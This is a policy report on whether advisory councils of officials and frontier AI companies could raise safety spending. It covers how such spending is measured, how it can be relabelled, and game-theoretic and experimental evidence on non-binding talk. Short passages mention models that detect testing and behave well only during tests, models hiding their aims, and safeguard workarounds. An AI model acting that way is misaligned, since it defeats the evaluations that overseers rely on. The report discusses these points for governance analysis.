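# Coordinating Frontier AI Safety Investment Through Joint Government and Industry Bodies

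## Frontier AI developers, public bodies and the councils that join them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Only a handful exist. Governments test some of their models and have begun to write rules for them, but each company still largely decides for itself how much to spend on making its models safe. One proposal for raising that spending is a standing council of officials and companies. Its members would discuss where safety work ought to be in several years' time and publish what they agreed, but the council could not make anyone act on it. Could such a council change what companies spend on safety?

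Safety investment, or safety spending, is the money, computing power and staff time used to understand, prevent or detect serious harm from AI systems. It includes computing power because safety experiments use scarce machines that a company could otherwise use to train or sell a product.

### Who pays for safety work, and who decides

The companies that signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 make a convenient list of the American developers. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Most reports now refer to Elon Musk's xAI as SpaceX. Nvidia differs from the others because its main business is selling the chips they train on. The list omits Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which also train highly capable models.

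Frontier AI developers pay for much of the safety work on their own systems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Most such efforts were voluntary.

Governments pay for a smaller share, mainly through testing institutes. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department that was called CAISI until the autumn. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press,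 2026). Research councils such as the US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation fund academic work, as do private foundations. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is among the largest of these foundations.

Nobody draws up a joint budget for all this, and the resources needed for the work are split between companies and governments. Companies hold the models. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), outside evaluators get access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. An institute or a foundation can hardly plan three years of research on systems that it may not be allowed to examine. Governments hold resources that no company can buy. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified intelligence, expertise in defence against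 chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing environments. OpenAI was lobbying for a particular federal framework when it drew up that list, but the items are hard to dispute.

Authority inside the US government is also split among several agencies. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), assigned the design of a voluntary testing framework to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, in consultation with several other offices. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to fall under it. CAISSI, which does much of the civilian testing, belongs to none of those three. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, and a White House official blamed coordination problems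 with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The testing framework was finished in August, but the White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A company planning next year's safety work therefore has to guess what the government will look for, as well as what its rivals are doing.

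### What a deliberation council is, and what it is not

A joint body is a standing organisation of officials and companies that meets repeatedly. A deliberation council is a joint body, attached to a ministry, that discusses and reports on policy but cannot decide it. The model is the Japanese *shingikai*, such as the Industrial Structure Council, which advises the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. For this report, a joint body's most important product is a shared vision, a published account of where an industry should be in several years. Members agree on it in the joint body, and it is meant to guide their spending. Economists use the term indicative planning for steering private investment through forecasts and targets rather than orders.

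People easily confuse such a council with four other kinds of body.

A *regulator* makes binding rules and can punish those who break them. For example, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards that carmakers must meet. A deliberation council could recommend such a standard, but another body would have to adopt it.

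A *trade association* has companies as members and no government officials. The main one in this field is the Frontier Model Forum. The accord's signatories agreed in December to coordinate their efforts through it, according to *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. The Forum can speak for its members but cannot commit a government to anything. Governments have no seat on it, so they cannot put awkward questions on its agenda.

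A *standards body* writes technical specifications. In 2023, for example, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how organisations should manage their AI systems. Such a specification describes how to do a task properly, but it does not set how much a company should spend on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. A shared vision is mainly meant to address those problems.

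A *research consortium* spends its own money on common projects. Sematech, which American chipmakers founded in 1987 with help from the Defense Department, is the standard example. Members of a deliberation council instead keep their money and spend it in their own laboratories.

Some proposals fit more than one of these categories. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government commission. Companies would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release. According to Nguyen and colleagues, participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deployment in the United States. A body built on this pattern would look like a council, since public and industry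 representatives both sit on FINRA's board, but it would be a regulator once it could keep a model off the market.

The US government's Super Intelligence Force, set up in October 2026, also falls short of the definition, because it meets frontier developers but does not include them as members. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its three vice chairs are officials too. *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, in the Hindustan Times, lists two outside participants, neither of whom represents a frontier developer. The task force is not yet a standing body either. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Ashley Gold, 2026) reports that it began a 120-day window for its work at its first official meeting on 15 October.

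### The levers a government may hold

A state lever is a way for government to change what a firm gains or loses. The table lists the main levers and how governments were using them on frontier developers in December 2026.

| Lever | What it changes for a developer | Present use |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Whether it may release a model at all | No general licence in the US or the EU |
| Export control | Whether foreigners may use its models | US, against Anthropic, June 2026 |
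| Procurement | Whether public bodies and their contractors buy from it | US, against Anthropic, since March 2026 |
| Subsidy and other support | What it costs to build and operate | US, through faster data-centre permits and joint science projects |
| Computing power and classified knowledge | What it can test and learn | US and UK, through government testing |
| Liability and penalties | What a failure costs it | US state laws and general product law; EU fines |

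The American record is the fullest, but it is inconsistent. Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance before a model's release. Developers may instead give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in May after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the former presidential AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it. That draft had also ruled out licensing.

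Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend all use of two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. This was close to what the order had disclaimed. Anthropic switched both models off for its customers. The government acted because another company had found a way around Fable's safeguards, Hadas Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the workarounds were simple and that other public models had similar ones. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter quoted by Reuters in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI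 models*. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), called the department's action the first major American use of export controls on AI models rather than chips. OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model the same month because the government asked it to, and the request may well have carried more weight while a rival's products were switched off.

Government procurement can discourage safety work as well as encourage it. In March the Secretary of War barred Anthropic's products from his department's supply chain. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), attributes the decision to Anthropic's insistence on contractual limits to government use of its models, and to its public statements about them. The government argued that a model that might refuse to cooperate during a military operation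 could cost lives. A California court ruled for Anthropic in August on one of the two statutes involved. In September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion under the other, holding that the law requires no bad intent by the supplier, as another law firm, Steptoe, explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has challenged that ruling. OpenAI has proposed using procurement to encourage safety work, by banning federal purchases of frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation.

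Government support comes with fewer conditions. In *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House promotes the Genesis Mission, which joins 15 agencies with industry and the national laboratories, and faster federal permits for data centres. It presents both as ways to win a race.

On liability, Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has pointed to existing product-liability law in an interview that MeriTalk summarised in *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. State legislatures have gone further, with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI sees the requirements they share as the start of a national consensus. It wants Congress to build on these measures and then override state rules on the same risks.

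The European Union relies on legal duties backed by fines. Its AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can impose fines from August 2026. These can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Several American companies have signed the accompanying Code of Practice, which is a recognised way to meet these duties. A revised product-liability directive, which expressly covers software, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

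The United Kingdom relies mainly on agreement with developers, who let the AI Security Institute test their models in return for its expertise and its links to the security services. This gives the government limited leverage, which lasts only as long as the companies value what the institute can tell them.

None of the American interventions was based on how much a company was spending on safety. The June order did lead to promises of safety work, though, and companies on any future council would remember it. Any agreement they reached might result more from what the Commerce Department had shown it could do than from discussion.

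### The argument for a council

The case for a council that can only advise rests on four premises.

1. **Safety spending can be identified.** Members cannot agree to raise a quantity that nobody can pick out. If a company can meet a target by renaming a security team, the published figure rises and nothing else does. What matters is additionality, the extent to which a programme adds spending that would not otherwise have happened.

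2. **Safety spending is too low, partly because firms are unsure of one another.** This premise describes an assurance problem, in which each firm would spend more if it were confident that the others would too. The rival diagnosis is free-riding, in which a firm gains from others' spending and holds back its own even when the others are certain to spend. Both may be present at once, and the argument needs only that the first accounts for a good part of the shortfall.

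3. **A shared vision changes expectations.** A company has to read the published document and conclude that its competitors will probably act on it. A text vague enough for everyone to sign might leave every member's forecast of the others exactly where it was.

4. **Something other than compulsion keeps members to the vision.** Candidates include reputation, outside auditors, insurers, investors and the prospect of meeting the same people again next quarter. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor what the companies do.

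If all four premises hold, a council could raise safety spending without any new legal power. The second premise fits least easily with the others. If a council persuaded every developer that the others were about to spend heavily, firms facing an assurance problem would spend more, but a firm inclined to free-ride would see a chance to spend less, and the council would have made matters worse.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test against historical cases, because most councils cited as successes belonged to ministries that had other powers over firms to fall back on. For much of the period when its councils earned their reputation, Japan's industry ministry also helped decide which firms could obtain foreign currency and import technology.

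## What counts as safety spending and how it is measured

The first of the four premises is that safety spending can be identified. Money, computing power and staff time are each hard to measure, and deciding which work has safety as its purpose is even harder.

### Money, chips and people

Money is the natural unit because it puts salaries, chips and outside contracts on one scale. But companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so most recent discussion has been about computing power.

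A company measures computing power by logging the hours each chip runs and converting different chips to a common unit. Anthropic argues that computing power is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. An auditor can compare the logged hours with the number of chips the company owns or rents. But some safety research depends more on people than on machines, as Anthropic concedes in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For example, ten people studying how a model might help a terrorist need almost no chips. A company could double that sort of work without much changing the share of its computing power that goes to safety.

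Staff counts would include those ten people, but they depend on job titles and become less informative as AI does more of the research. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a human oversaw it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of the research budget that goes to capital. As that share rises, a headcount covers less of the effort.

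None of these units measures the sales a company loses through delay, which could well exceed the cost of the safety research itself. HeadTopics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses* reports that in late 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed training the company's next model by six weeks and promised a 14-day pause before using any new model to help build its successor. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its safety requirements slow its releases.

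### Four hard cases

When deciding whether to count an activity as safety spending, it helps to ask what the work is for and whether the company would have paid for it anyway (additionality). The two questions often lead to different conclusions.

**Training a model to follow instructions.** In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had people rank a model's answers, then trained the model to give answers like the ones they preferred. OpenAI presented this as alignment work, meaning work to make a system behave as its makers intend. Raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. A developer with no interest in safety would have done this training anyway,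 because it improved the product with so little extra computing. Basic instruction training therefore fails the second question. Training a model to refuse help with a biological weapon is a better candidate for safety spending, since it wins few customers.

**Interpretability research** is the study of what happens inside a model, usually to detect problems that the model's answers do not reveal. Its results can also help people build stronger models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) described small mechanisms that let a model continue patterns from earlier in a text. Within a year, Fu, Dao and colleagues had used tests based on such mechanisms to design a new kind of language model, described in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. No auditor could have predicted this when the first project was funded, so it seems fairer to classify research by its purpose when the money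 is spent than by what others later do with it.

Some proposals draw a stricter line between safety and capability work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts computing power as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather misclassify safety work as capability work than the reverse. That mistake does little harm when the goal is to limit capability research. It would do more harm in a council, because members would have less reason to do research that serves both ends if it earned no credit, and some of the most useful safety research is of that kind.

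**Securing model weights.** The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to attack them and describes five levels of protection, the highest designed to withstand the most capable states. Companies have a commercial reason to keep their weights from competitors, so only spending on protection beyond what that requires counts as additional. The same guards and engineers often provide both kinds of protection, so any split between the two is an estimate.

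**Testing required by law.** Testing under the EU's AI Act plainly counts as safety spending, but no council can take credit for it, because the law requires it. The American case is less clear. The federal scheme for testing models before release is called voluntary, though Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* puts that word in quotation marks. After the export controls of June 2026, a company might reasonably regard the testing as compulsory. Its spending would then be a response to the Commerce Department, regardless of what a council later published.

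### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published the most precise figure, reporting that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation among the work Anthropic counted as safety. The share was 12 per cent for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, so it calls both figures conservative.

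The figure covers one week at one company and excludes the chips that serve customers, so safety research would make up less than 6 per cent of all Anthropic's computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor these measurements.

Anthropic's securities filings do not supply the missing dollar figure for safety spending. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the draft prospectus Reuters reviewed in September did not disclose spending on safety research. The draft described the returns on safety investment as unclear and acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for chips, money and skilled researchers. Coverage of the public versions filed in October and November has not reported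 a safety figure either. Those filings do give total computing and infrastructure costs, which were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Because that total covers far more than research, taking six per cent of it, or about $540 million, would not be a valid way to estimate safety spending.

The staffing figures have a similar gap. Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving 100 more technical employees to safety projects, after dozens had already moved. He called the 100 a substantial fraction of the technical staff. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites the public prospectus for a total of about 5,300 employees in September, so the 100 are about 2 per cent of the workforce. Neither number shows how many people were working on safety before.

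OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review in September that the company had shifted 5 to 10 per cent of its computing resources from training new models to safety work, according to HeadTopics. OpenAI has not given safety work's earlier share, so its current share is unclear. It would be 7 to 12 per cent if the earlier share was 2 per cent, and 15 to 20 per cent if it was 10 per cent.

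In August, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring required about 20 per cent extra computing power, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20 per cent is relative to the computing power used to run the monitored models, and that it varies with the workload. The figure does not mean that OpenAI devotes a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers to monitoring. If the monitored models used a tenth of the company's computing power, monitoring them would add 2 per cent to the total.

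No comparable public figure appears to exist for Google, Meta, SpaceX, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The system cards that companies publish with new models generally describe tests and their results but not what the tests cost. The 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance, but spending was not one of them.

### One-third and one-fifth

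The best-known spending target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors published in *Science* in May 2024. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety.

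The one-third target was more a statement of priority than an accounting rule. "Ethical use" includes much work on fairness and inclusion that has little to do with the serious harms in the definition used here. Anthropic's 6 per cent is therefore not directly comparable with the target, although a wider definition would have to raise Anthropic's figure more than fivefold to reach one-third. No frontier developer appears to have adopted the target.

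OpenAI had made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date to this effort over four years.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Days later Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20 per cent. Kahn relied on about half a dozen unnamed people, but his account fits what Leike said publicly.

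In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a group of US senators that the company had always meant the 20 per cent to apply to safety work across the company, not to a single team. This reading is broader than the original promise, and under it OpenAI could count work already under way in other departments. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing whether it met even the broader version.

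The phrase "secured to date" was a second weakness because it tied the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that computing power later grew tenfold, the company could keep its promise by giving safety a fifth of the original amount, which would be only 2 per cent of the new total.

Firm numbers have been scarce since then. None of the four commitments in the White House accord of September 2026 sets a share of spending, as Hiscott and Hendrycks show. In November a LessWrong post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), proposed tying a spending target to a level of capability on ECI, an index on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 per cent is based on the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes on safety, which is a loose analogy. Still, a trigger of this kind lets companies agree to a large share before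 any of them has to spend it.

### Why targets invite relabelling

A company that must raise the share of its spending that goes to safety can do more safety work or relabel existing work as safety. Relabelling costs almost nothing, and outsiders would find it hard to check because managers know far more about what each project is for. It need not involve a lie, since many projects serve both safety and another purpose.

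The best measurement of this behaviour comes from Chinese tax records. From 2008, a firm in China could cut its corporate income tax rate from 25 to 15 per cent by qualifying as a high-technology enterprise. One condition was that it spend at least 3, 4 or 6 per cent of its sales on research, depending on its size. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines how firms behaved around those thresholds.

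Far more firms reported research spending just above a threshold than just below it, and their other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the same points. Chinese accounts recorded research as a kind of administrative expense, so a firm could reach the threshold by relabelling other administrative costs as research. Relabelling accounted for an estimated 24.2 per cent of reported research, based on a model of firms' choices fitted to these patterns.

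The other three-quarters or so was genuine, so the programme did increase real research. In the study's simulations, a threshold even worked better than an ordinary tax credit where relabelling is common. The study is therefore not an argument against targets as such. How far it applies to AI is uncertain. A council has no tax cut to offer, which weakens the motive to relabel. But it also has no tax inspectors, and safety research is much harder to distinguish from capability research than research is from office costs, so the relabelled share could turn out to be more than a quarter.

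Whether a developer meets a target for safety spending can depend heavily on how that spending is defined. Suppose a developer has a research budget of $5 billion and has agreed to spend 20 per cent of it, or $1 billion, on safety. The broad definition counts anything with a safety benefit, while the narrow one counts only work that is mainly for safety and that the developer would not have done anyway for commercial or legal reasons.

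| Activity | Broad definition ($ million) | Narrow definition ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and tests for dangerous capabilities | 250 | 250 |
| Interpretability research | 100 | 100 |
| Training models to follow instructions | 450 | 0 |
| Securing model weights | 200 | 50 |
| Testing required by law | 50 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,050** | **400** |
| **Share of research budget** | **21%** | **8%** |

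The company meets the 20 per cent target under the broad definition and misses it by $600 million under the narrow one, although its staff and their work are the same in both cases. It can also meet the target under the narrow definition without spending more. Suppose $3 billion of the research budget pays for training models that the company is about to sell. If the accountants move that sum from research to production, the research budget falls from $5 billion to $2 billion, and the $400 million that counts as safety spending under the narrow definition becomes 20 per cent of it. A council would therefore have to define the research budget as carefully as it defines safety work.

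Better records would make safety spending easier to measure. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every computing job with its owner, chips and purpose, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capability work, and an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish where false reporting carries penalties, eventually in their financial disclosures. They do not think the basic version would hold up against a company determined to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points of a company's research computing, the margin of error would be as large as the entire safety share Anthropic reported. Such an audit could catch a company that claimed 20 per cent and used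 5, but it could hardly show whether a company had moved from 6 to 8.

Contributions to joint funds such as the Alignment Project are easier to verify, because the money leaves the company.

### Spending targets and outcome targets

A company can instead promise a result. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. By 1 January 2027 the method had to perform at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological-weapons safeguards between April and September.

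Renaming a team would not have met that goal, and spending more than necessary would have earned no credit. A spending target, by contrast, penalizes efficiency, because a company's reported share falls if it finds a way to do the same safety work with half the chips.

But outcome targets can be manipulated in other ways. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result. A company can also pick goals it already expects to reach, and Anthropic had said at the outset that it was moderately confident about this one. Airlines can set targets for accident rates because everyone agrees on what a crash is, but many of the worst AI risks have no such count, and tests are an uncertain substitute. Anthropic's draft prospectus calls a model's potential to detect that it is being tested a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess safety. A model that behaves well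 only during tests could meet an outcome target and still be dangerous.

A council would have to rely mainly on spending figures for problems that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as whether a model is hiding its aims. Spending figures would also help if companies are holding back because they are unsure what their rivals are doing, since years before any result is due, quarterly figures would show whether competitors have started work. Companies would need common rules for what counts as safety work and what counts as total spending, along with a published list of projects so that outsiders could challenge what is labeled as safety. Where a good test exists, as with jailbreaks, a council could instead set a target with a deadline and have someone outside the company score the result.

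## Why developers may underspend on safety and what discussion can change

A council that can only hold discussions is well suited to easing developers' doubts about one another, which are one cause of low safety spending, but much less suited to preventing free-riding and racing.

In an assurance problem, companies hold back on safety spending because each doubts that the others will invest. A free-rider holds back even when it is sure they will. For instance, a company that reads its rivals' published research on deceptive models gets much of the benefit without paying for it. In a race, a company cuts safety work to finish first because it expects the winner to keep most of the profit or power that a very capable system brings.

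### Telling the causes apart

All three causes lead to the same low spending, so telling them apart requires looking at how a company reacts to its rivals. A company with an assurance problem raises its spending once it has good evidence that others have raised theirs. A free-rider cuts its spending when others raise theirs. It drops research that its rivals now publish but keeps paying for protection that benefits only itself, such as guarding its own model weights. A racer shortens tests when a rival is about to release a model and lengthens them when it has a comfortable lead, and it cuts the time it spends on safety before it cuts the money.

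Nobody outside the companies can run this test yet, because it needs several years of comparable spending figures from several developers. The existing evidence is ambiguous. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. A firm might write such a clause whether it faced an assurance problem or was simply racing. A promise to add safeguards once rivals had done so would be better evidence of an assurance problem.

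OpenAI and Anthropic both moved resources into safety work in late 2026. One company may have been responding to the other, or both to the same administration. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run is hard to reconcile with an all-out race, unless the company thought it would keep its lead despite the delay.

A company may also spend little on safety because it thinks the danger is small. In that case it is already spending what it wants to, and learning that its rivals plan to spend more would not change its decision.

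### A worked example

Suppose two developers each choose high or low safety spending. The table shows how much one developer gains, in arbitrary points, under each combination of choices. The gains are the same for the other developer when the roles are swapped.

| Own choice | Rival spends high | Rival spends low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 0 |
| Low, in the assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Low, in the free-riding game | 5 | 2 |

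Suppose a developer in the assurance game believes its rival will spend high with probability p. Spending high then earns the developer 4p on average, and spending low earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. High spending is better when 4p exceeds 2 + p, that is, when p is above 2/3. Two developers who each put the chance at one-half will both spend low and get 2, although both would prefer to spend high together and get 4. If each makes a statement that raises the other's estimate to three-quarters, both will switch to high spending without being paid or threatened.

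In the free-riding game, a developer that expects its rival to spend high with probability p earns an average of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, by spending low. Spending high earns 4p, which is lower for every possible value of p. Even a developer certain that its rival will spend high does better by spending low, so talk does not lead it to spend high.

Suppose that low spending in the free-riding game carries a penalty of f points, such as a fine or a lost contract, whatever the rival does. Low spending now earns 5 − f against a high spender and 2 − f against a low one. If f is below 1, low spending is still always the better choice. If f is above 2, high spending is always better, and the developers don't need to discuss it. Between 1 and 2, the game becomes an assurance problem, in which high spending is better once p is above 2 − f. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a developer needs to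 think only that its rival is more likely than not to spend high. A council that raises this confidence can therefore bring about high spending with a penalty that would be too weak to guarantee it alone, but it cannot do much if the penalty is close to zero.

A race has the same structure as the free-riding game, but the temptation to spend low is bigger. If the 5 becomes 10, a penalty has to exceed 6 before a developer will match a rival's high spending. With penalties between 2 and 6, each developer wants to spend high if the other spends low, and low if the other spends high, so only one ends up spending high. No penalty turns this version into an assurance problem, so there is no longer a middle range in which a council is useful.

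Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield worked through the same kind of reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which they wrote while working with OpenAI. They argued that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety, and named five things that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to a number in the example:

- high trust, which is a higher p
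- shared upside, a better result when both cooperate (the 4)
- low exposure, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone (the 0)
- low advantage, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperator (the 3 or the 5)
- shared downside, a worse result when nobody cooperates (the 2)

In the assurance game, improving any one of the four payoffs by one point lowers the required p from 2/3 to 1/2. Discussion directly affects only trust, but it might also change what companies believe about the payoffs, for example by persuading them that an accident at one laboratory would lead to regulation of them all. Askell and her co-authors thought it was worth correcting misconceptions, including the belief that AI development is simply a race.

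### When the same firms meet every year

Developers do not make this choice once. Suppose the two firms in the free-riding game choose every year, and each follows a simple rule: spend high until the other spends low, then spend low for good. Let δ be the weight that a developer gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Following the rule earns 4 every year. Breaking it earns 5 once and 2 in each later year. Following it is at least as good when

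4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Most businesses value next year's income at far more than a third of this year's, so this looks like an easy condition to meet.

Meeting this condition does not guarantee high spending, because two firms that expect the worst of each other will still both spend little every year. Repetition turns free-riding into another assurance problem. If δ is 1/2, a developer should adopt the rule only if it thinks the chance that its rival has done so is above 2/3, the same threshold as before. If δ is 0.8, the threshold falls to 2/9. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a standing council of firms that are tempted to free-ride. The council could tell each firm that the others are following the rule, and regular meetings would remind them that they will face the same choice next year.

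The rule works only if firms can see each other's spending. If a developer can cheat for two years before its rival notices, the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least 0.58. With a four-year delay, δ must be at least about 0.76. Audits might never detect small amounts of cheating.

The expected end of a race is a more serious difficulty. In a final year, neither firm fears later punishment, so both spend low. If both know when that year will come, they have nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain end does less damage, but it still reduces δ, because δ includes the chance that the race will continue. A developer might value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's but see only a 35 per cent chance that the race will still be open. Its δ is then about 0.32, just too low to sustain cooperation. With a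 prize of 10 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 3/4. Companies only have to believe that some model will soon give its owner a lead that nobody can close, even if they are wrong, for this problem to arise.

### What happens when people talk in the laboratory

Economists have run experiments on this kind of discussion for decades, usually with students playing for small sums. They call the assurance game a stag hunt, after two hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. They call the free-riding game the prisoner's dilemma.

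In the best-known stag hunt experiment, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, offered pairs of players a safe choice worth 800 points whatever the other did. The risky choice was worth 1,000 points if both made it and nothing otherwise, so it was the better choice only for a player who thought the other was more than 80 per cent likely to make it too. Without communication, no pairs reached the 1,000-point outcome. When one player could first make a non-binding announcement of what they intended to do, 53 per cent of pairs reached it. When both players made such announcements at the same time, 90 per cent did. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, interprets the messages as reassuring players who already wanted the better outcome but doubted each other.

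That experiment's payoffs made talk more likely to work, because a player who meant to choose safely would get 800 points regardless and so had no reason to mislead anyone. In the assurance game, a developer that plans to spend low does have a reason to mislead its rival, since it gets 3 if the rival spends high and only 2 if the rival spends low. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk should fail in such a game, because a player would promise high spending whatever they planned to do.

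Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested this objection with 160 volunteers in Manchester, who each played ten rounds against changing opponents. In a game with the same payoffs as the 1992 experiment, announcements by both players raised the share of pairs reaching the best outcome from 2 to 70 per cent. In another game, the researchers changed the payoffs so that a player who chose the safe option gained if the other took the risk. Players made much the same promises, but the share rose only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent. Even when both players had promised to take the risk, they did so less than half the time.

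*Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) found nearly the opposite in Barcelona, which makes this result less discouraging for a council. Charness also used games to which Aumann's objection applies, and one had the same 2/3 threshold as the example above. In that game, a written message from one player raised the share of pairs reaching the best outcome from 21 to 84 per cent. A harder game had a threshold of 7/8, the same as the Manchester game in which talk had so little effect, and 86 per cent of pairs still reached the best outcome.

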